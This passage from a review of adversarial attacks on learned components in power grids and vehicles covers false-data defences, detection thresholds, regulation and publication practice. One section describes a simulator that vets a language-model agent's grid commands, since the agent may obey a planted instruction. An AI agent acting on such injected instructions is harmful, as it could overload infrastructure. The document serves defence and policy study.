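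Shuffling sensors can be worse than no defence if the attacker learns the secret. On the 14-bus test network with no shuffling, 31% of the false changes landed where the attacker wanted and escaped detection. When the researchers shuffled a fifth of the sensors and gave the attacker the secret, the figure rose to 46%, because the wrongly restored labels sent some false values back to their targets.

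Haider and colleagues tested the defence against an adaptive attacker, a second reinforcement-learning agent that sees the defender's latest settings. They trained the attacker, trained the defender against it, and then trained the attacker again. For the paper's main agent, the share of hidden changes that reached their targets stayed below 2.6% on all three networks. The error in the recovered readings at those targets rose sharply.

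| Network | Error against prepared attacks | Error against the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57 buses | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118 buses | 5.0% | 20.6% |

The paper describes this as a rise of up to 2.6 times, but its figures for the largest network give about four times. The stealth figure differs from the other measure because it counts only changes that hit the intended sensor unnoticed, while a change that misses its target or sets off an alarm can still spoil the data. Judged by the stealth figure alone, the adaptive attacker would seem to have achieved almost nothing.

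The team also ran the trained agent on laboratory equipment with one physical sensor unit and 18 simulated ones, with a shuffle every three seconds. It neutralised 290 of 342 attacked sets of readings, about 85%. After each shuffle, the control system took 78 milliseconds on average, and 383 at worst, to process its first data under the new labels. Losing readings for a third of a second could matter on a grid that is already under strain.

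An attacker may relearn the labels after a shuffle. Haider and colleagues argue that he would have to do so before the next set of readings, within 17 to 33 milliseconds, while the control centre itself needs 17 to 92 milliseconds for an easier version of the task. Their threat model excludes anyone faster. But the labels appear to stay fixed for three seconds in the laboratory test. If they do, an attacker who needed a tenth of a second would miss only the first few sets, so his learning time should be compared with the interval between shuffles. Shorter intervals protect better, but they also bring more blind spells.

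### Responding to the worst attack

A defender can also prepare for an attack that gets through. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, train a controller for batteries that support a grid when someone forces its power stations to cut their output. The method works in three stages:

1. A program finds the cheapest way to run the grid in normal conditions.
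2. An adversary chooses which generators to cut, and by how much, to do the most damage. The cuts, each counted as a fraction of a generator's output, may add up to at most *K*. With *K* = 2, he can stop two generators or halve four.
3. The batteries charge or discharge so as to bring voltages and line flows back within limits at the lowest cost.

Training repeats this over many starting conditions, so the controller learns to respond to the worst case in each rather than to a fixed list of attacks. Solving the third stage from scratch during an emergency would take time, and the grid might change before the answer was ready. According to the paper, the trained controller computed its response in 0.21 milliseconds and brought standard test networks back within normal limits.

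That time covers only the calculation. Somebody still has to notice the attack, and the batteries have to deliver the power. If a generator loses 50 megawatts and the battery beside it can supply 30, another source must cover the other 20. At 30 megawatts, a battery that holds 60 megawatt-hours lasts two hours. The adversary in this study can attack only generators that have batteries beside them, which favours the defence. The controller reacts to the attack it observes, so false readings could make it respond to the wrong one.

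### Simulating what an agent's command would do

A language-model agent that can operate equipment needs a check on its commands before they reach the equipment. One approach extends the simulated check on topology controllers, described earlier, to every command the agent issues. A separate program simulates each command and refuses it if the result would break a limit.

Suppose three identical lines each carry 40 megawatts and can carry up to 70. An agent asks to switch one off. The simulation shows 60 on each of the others, so the program approves. If the agent then asks to switch off a second line, the simulation shows 120 on the last one, and the program refuses. The decision is the same whether the agent made a mistake or obeyed a planted instruction, because the program never reads the agent's reasons.

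The program must approve commands one at a time and update its model after each. If two agents ask to switch off different lines at the same moment, and the program tests both requests against the same starting state, each looks safe, but approving both puts 120 megawatts on one line.

As with topology controllers, a false state estimate can make the simulation check give a wrong result. The check also detects only the consequences that the simulation models. For example, a command that disables an alarm would pass a grid simulator's check because it changes no line flow. Such commands need a fixed ban or a person's approval, as in the Booz Allen tests.

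### Testing with a search that knows of the defence

Some defences block a search without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every input to the nearest ten before the model sees it. Small changes to the input then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient search fails. An attacker who knows about the rounding can still fool the model by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, then choosing a change large enough to cross a rounding step.

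An and colleagues tested whether LogiC-Diff's advantage comes only from hiding the gradient. One attack, which replaces the steps that block the gradient with a smooth approximation and averages over the defence's random choices, raised LogiC-Diff's error to 0.238, compared with 0.197 under an ordinary gradient attack. Another, which moves its inputs back inside the rules after every step, raised the error to 0.201. A third, which uses no gradient, had little success, though it did better with more queries. LogiC-Diff still had the lowest error of the methods under each attack, so hiding the gradient isn't the only reason for its advantage.

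An adaptive test is only as strong as its attacker. The first attacker that Haider and colleagues used trained for 10,000 steps, while the defending agent had trained for 40,000, and a longer search might have done more damage. The ship-collision agent in an earlier section recovered most of its success after further training against the changed system. A defender should therefore keep searching until more effort reveals no worse failures, and report how much effort that took.

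### When almost every alarm is false

Detectors look much better in experiments than in use, because attacks are much rarer in real control rooms. Suppose a detector catches 93% of altered sets of readings, wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones, and one set in 100,000 is altered. Among a million sets, ten are altered and the detector catches about nine of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in roughly 1,100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

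The measures that Haider and colleagues report cover only attacked readings, so they don't include the false alarm rate for unattacked readings. A defender would need to know that rate before installing the system.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker introduce larger errors without being detected. Albustami and colleagues set the threshold of their single-reading test from the average number of steps *m* that the operator wants between false alarms. For two independent readings, their formula reduces to 2 × ln *m*. At 30 readings a second, a threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm about every three seconds, while one false alarm a day requires a threshold of 29.5. Because the residual grows with the square of the error, the higher threshold lets through errors about 1.8 times as large.

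Requiring several alarms in a row can help more. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million sets of readings, and the detector would still catch 80% of attacks that last that long. The improvement is smaller in practice because a broken meter or a storm can cause false alarms on many successive readings.

The right response to an alarm also depends on how often alarms are real. Suppose a shutdown costs $100,000 and an unstopped attack costs $10 million. If one alarm in 1,100 is real, shutting down at every alarm costs $100,000 each time and avoids an expected loss of about $9,000. Reading an independent meter for $100 is well worth it at every alarm, and the operator can shut down if the meter also disagrees with the suspect reading.

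## What do the rules require, and how much should researchers publish?

None of the main binding rules for vehicles and power grids yet explicitly requires testing learned components against deliberate manipulation. The EU's AI Act will come closest, but its duties for critical infrastructure start only in December 2027 and won't apply directly to cars. That leaves much of the testing to researchers, who then have to decide how much of their findings to publish.

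| Rule or document | Status | Testing of learned components against manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 (vehicles) | Binding | Not by name, though an authority could ask for it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (vehicles) | Voluntary, widely used to meet Regulation 155 | No, general cyber security |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (vehicles) | Voluntary | Covers errors of learned components, but its scope names no attacker |
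| North American reliability standards (grids) | Binding | No, general cyber security |
| EU network code on cybersecurity (grids) | Binding | No, general cyber security |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" |
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Advice | Yes, as a recommendation |

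### Vehicles

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer needs type approval for cyber security before it can sell a new vehicle model. Type approval is a government authority's certificate for the whole model. In June 2023, 58 parties applied the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). The regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the vehicle-security company VicOne.

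UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires an exhaustive risk assessment that covers the threats listed in an annex "as well as any other relevant risk". The manufacturer must test its security measures before approval, and the approval authority must also test a vehicle, alone or together with the manufacturer. The vehicle must supply data that lets investigators analyse an attack.

The regulation doesn't mention machine learning. Its list of threats includes false messages from impersonators and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its remedy for manipulated sensor information is to prevent unauthorised access. That doesn't help against an altered road sign, because nobody has accessed the car. An authority could treat such a sign as another relevant risk and ask for tests. However, authorities concentrate their own tests on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment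 rates as high, so if a manufacturer underrates attacks on perception, authorities are less likely to test for them.

Manufacturers widely use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation 155. The standard sets out how to analyse threats, rate risks and verify protections over a vehicle's life, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests for a perception model. The regulation refers to it only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know.

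ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 (ISO, 2024), covers learned components. It usefully goes beyond component accuracy to address unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in its AI parts, and it helps a manufacturer argue that no unreasonable risk remains. But a manufacturer could make that argument by considering only ordinary noise and bad weather. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* reports that the document also stresses cyber security measures, though that is not the same as requiring a test. In February 2026 ISO changed the document's status code to the one for standards due for revision, so the next edition could close this gap.

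### Power grids

In the United States and much of Canada, owners and operators of the main transmission grid must follow the critical-infrastructure protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). These standards classify control systems by the harm their loss could cause, and base the requirements for access control, software updates and monitoring on that classification. Operators must check the more important systems for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, and run an active assessment of the most important ones in a test environment at least every three years. One standard also requires operators to protect real-time data from alteration in transit between control centres, which is one way the false readings described earlier could arise.

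These checks all concern computers, networks and data links. A load forecaster that reacts badly to a false but plausible temperature could pass them all, because its computer is sound and the temperature arrived through a permitted channel.

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024), a network code for cross-border electricity flows. It entered into force on 13 June 2024 and sets minimum and advanced requirements, according to *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)*, a summary by the Austrian grid operator APG. Europex's *Network Code on Cybersecurity for Cross-Border Electricity Flows* lists risk assessments and information security management systems among the duties.

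For learned components, the most promising part of the code may be its required exercises. The entities whose failure would do the most harm must hold one every three years with at least one attack scenario, according to Industrial News' *The EU’s new cybersecurity network code unpacked*. The scenarios come from each entity's risk assessment, so an operator could choose one with a falsified forecast. Such an exercise would show how staff respond, which most simulations in the forecasting studies left out.

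### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, a summary without legal force, lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks to prevent. No other binding rule in the table names adversarial examples.

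High-risk systems include AI meant to serve as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. It now covers any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. According to the preamble, the provider determines the purpose, and a system meant only for performance optimisation, automation or user assistance has no safety function.

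A load forecaster sold to cut fuel costs has no safety function, so it is high-risk only if its failure endangers people. That is unlikely on an ordinary day but possible during restoration after a blackout, as in the simulation by Chao and colleagues, and it isn't clear which situation a regulator would consider. Learned detectors of false readings may not count as high-risk either, because the preamble to the original Act excludes components used solely for cyber security. An operator might therefore have no duty under the Act to test the detector meant to catch an attack.

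The Omnibus also delayed the start of duties for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that sells a single pressure-monitoring system to a private utility in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged design under the exemption for years. It is less clear whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change, and many learned components need regular retraining.

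The Act mostly leaves cars and certain other products to their own legislation. Lawmakers intend to add matching requirements to that legislation "in due course", with no general deadline. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, but the matching rules for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

Even for the systems it covers, Article 15 doesn't specify how strong an attack a system must withstand. A system could pass a test against an attacker who may change each reading by 1% and fail against one who may change it by 10%. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is intended to inform the standards that will have to fill in the missing detail. The compliance checklist *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes recorded robustness tests under difficult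 or imperfect conditions, wording that a test with fog would satisfy as easily as a test with an optimised patch.

A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for products with digital parts, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. How much this weakens those requirements depends on whether the declarations address adversarial examples or only matters such as passwords and updates.

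### Official advice for industrial plants

The most specific document for plant operators, guidance on AI in operational technology, has no legal force. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote it. It recommends adding adversarial inputs and data poisoning to threat models, and regular red teaming, in which testers attack the system on the owner's behalf. It advises operators to test first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then in the plant.

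Under the guidance, operators should also compare a model's false alarms with the number of genuine events and set limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional automation. The agencies concede that current international AI standards mostly fit office systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards required in plants. Operators following this advice must therefore decide alone which attacks to test and how hard to try them, and published research is the obvious source of help.

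### How researchers publish now

Few of these rules deal with publication. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under Regulation 155, authorities exchange their test methods through a secure database, and manufacturers can ask them to keep technical documents confidential, so a buyer can't see which attacks a car's perception system has withstood.

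Researchers mostly follow customs from computer security. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team waits 90. The agencies' guidance would extend disclosure to AI products' behaviour, with suppliers telling customers when they discover that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

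Some researchers also withhold part of their code. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely interfered with a car while a journalist drove it. They had been sharing their work with the manufacturer for about nine months, and planned to publish much of their code but leave out a crucial step that had taken them months to develop. Within days of the story, the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The attack didn't involve a learned component, but the case shows that disclosure can force a repair even when researchers don't publish a complete tool.

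Grid researchers usually avoid the problem by working on public test networks, which reveal nothing about a particular utility. Vehicle researchers often leave the car's maker unnamed. Both practices protect real systems, but they make it harder to judge how serious a result is. A utility can't tell from a 14-bus network how its own grid would respond, and car owners can't tell whether their car is affected.

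AI companies now face a similar choice with models that are good at hacking. They train public versions to refuse some requests, and may give selected testers or defenders fuller access. AISI's results from tests without those safeguards therefore show what a model can do rather than what any customer can get from it.

### The case for publishing

Other researchers can check whether a published attack works only if they have enough detail to repeat it. Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks on sign recognition from the descriptions in the original papers. On commercial cars, the attacks worked far less often than those papers had suggested. If the methods had been kept secret, manufacturers would have prepared for the wrong danger.

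Publication also brings defences. Liu and colleagues first presented their theorem on hidden false readings in 2009, and a 2010 reply proved which meters an operator has to protect. Operators too small to employ researchers gain the most, since they can use published tools that they could never develop themselves.

Publishing attack methods seems to have done little harm so far. Researchers have published ways to fool learned components for more than a decade, and no publicly confirmed attack on a grid or vehicle has used one, although investigators might not have recognised such an attack.

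### The case for holding back

Attacks described in papers used to be hard to carry out, which gave defenders a little protection. An attacker had to understand the paper, write the program and adapt it to a target. Language models reduce that work, as American agencies warned in August 2026. In the Monterrey intrusion, the models mainly sped up the use of known techniques, a category that includes published methods.

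Defenders may also be unable to use the warning in time. If a tenth of the operators who still have a weakness repair it each month, about 27% will have done so after a 90-day delay and about 72% after a year. If only 2% repair it each month, because the repair means replacing meters or retraining and recertifying a model, the figures are about 6% and 22%. A 90-day delay, which works for ordinary software, would then leave about 94% of the affected operators exposed when the full attack is published. Learned components are probably closer to this slow case because adversarial training has drawbacks.

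### What to release

The case for publishing is strongest for theorems, search methods and results on public benchmarks, which help defenders everywhere and tell an attacker little about a particular target. The case for withholding is strongest for material such as a finished attack input for a car on sale or the data of a working grid, which directly helps an attacker and adds little to anyone else's understanding. In their guidance, the agencies say that network diagrams, asset lists and similar engineering data have "enduring value" to adversaries, which supports this division. Researchers can reasonably publish the general results in full and share the target-specific material only with the manufacturer or operator and a few trusted checkers.

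Checking a claim doesn't always require releasing the tool. A laboratory with the relevant cars or a grid simulator could rerun submitted attacks, as the ARCH-COMP organisers do with counterexamples, and publish only whether each claim held up. The laboratory would need independent funding, because a manufacturer might not like the results.

Restricting AI models is harder to judge. It can slow an unskilled intruder who depends on a commercial service. But anyone can download open-weight models, and one of them, when given ready-made functions, came fairly close to the best commercial model on CritBench's live tasks. The restriction may give defenders only a limited head start. Whether they benefit depends on who gets the fuller access. A large utility with a security team may qualify as a trusted tester, but a small waterworks probably won't apply and would need someone else to run the tests.
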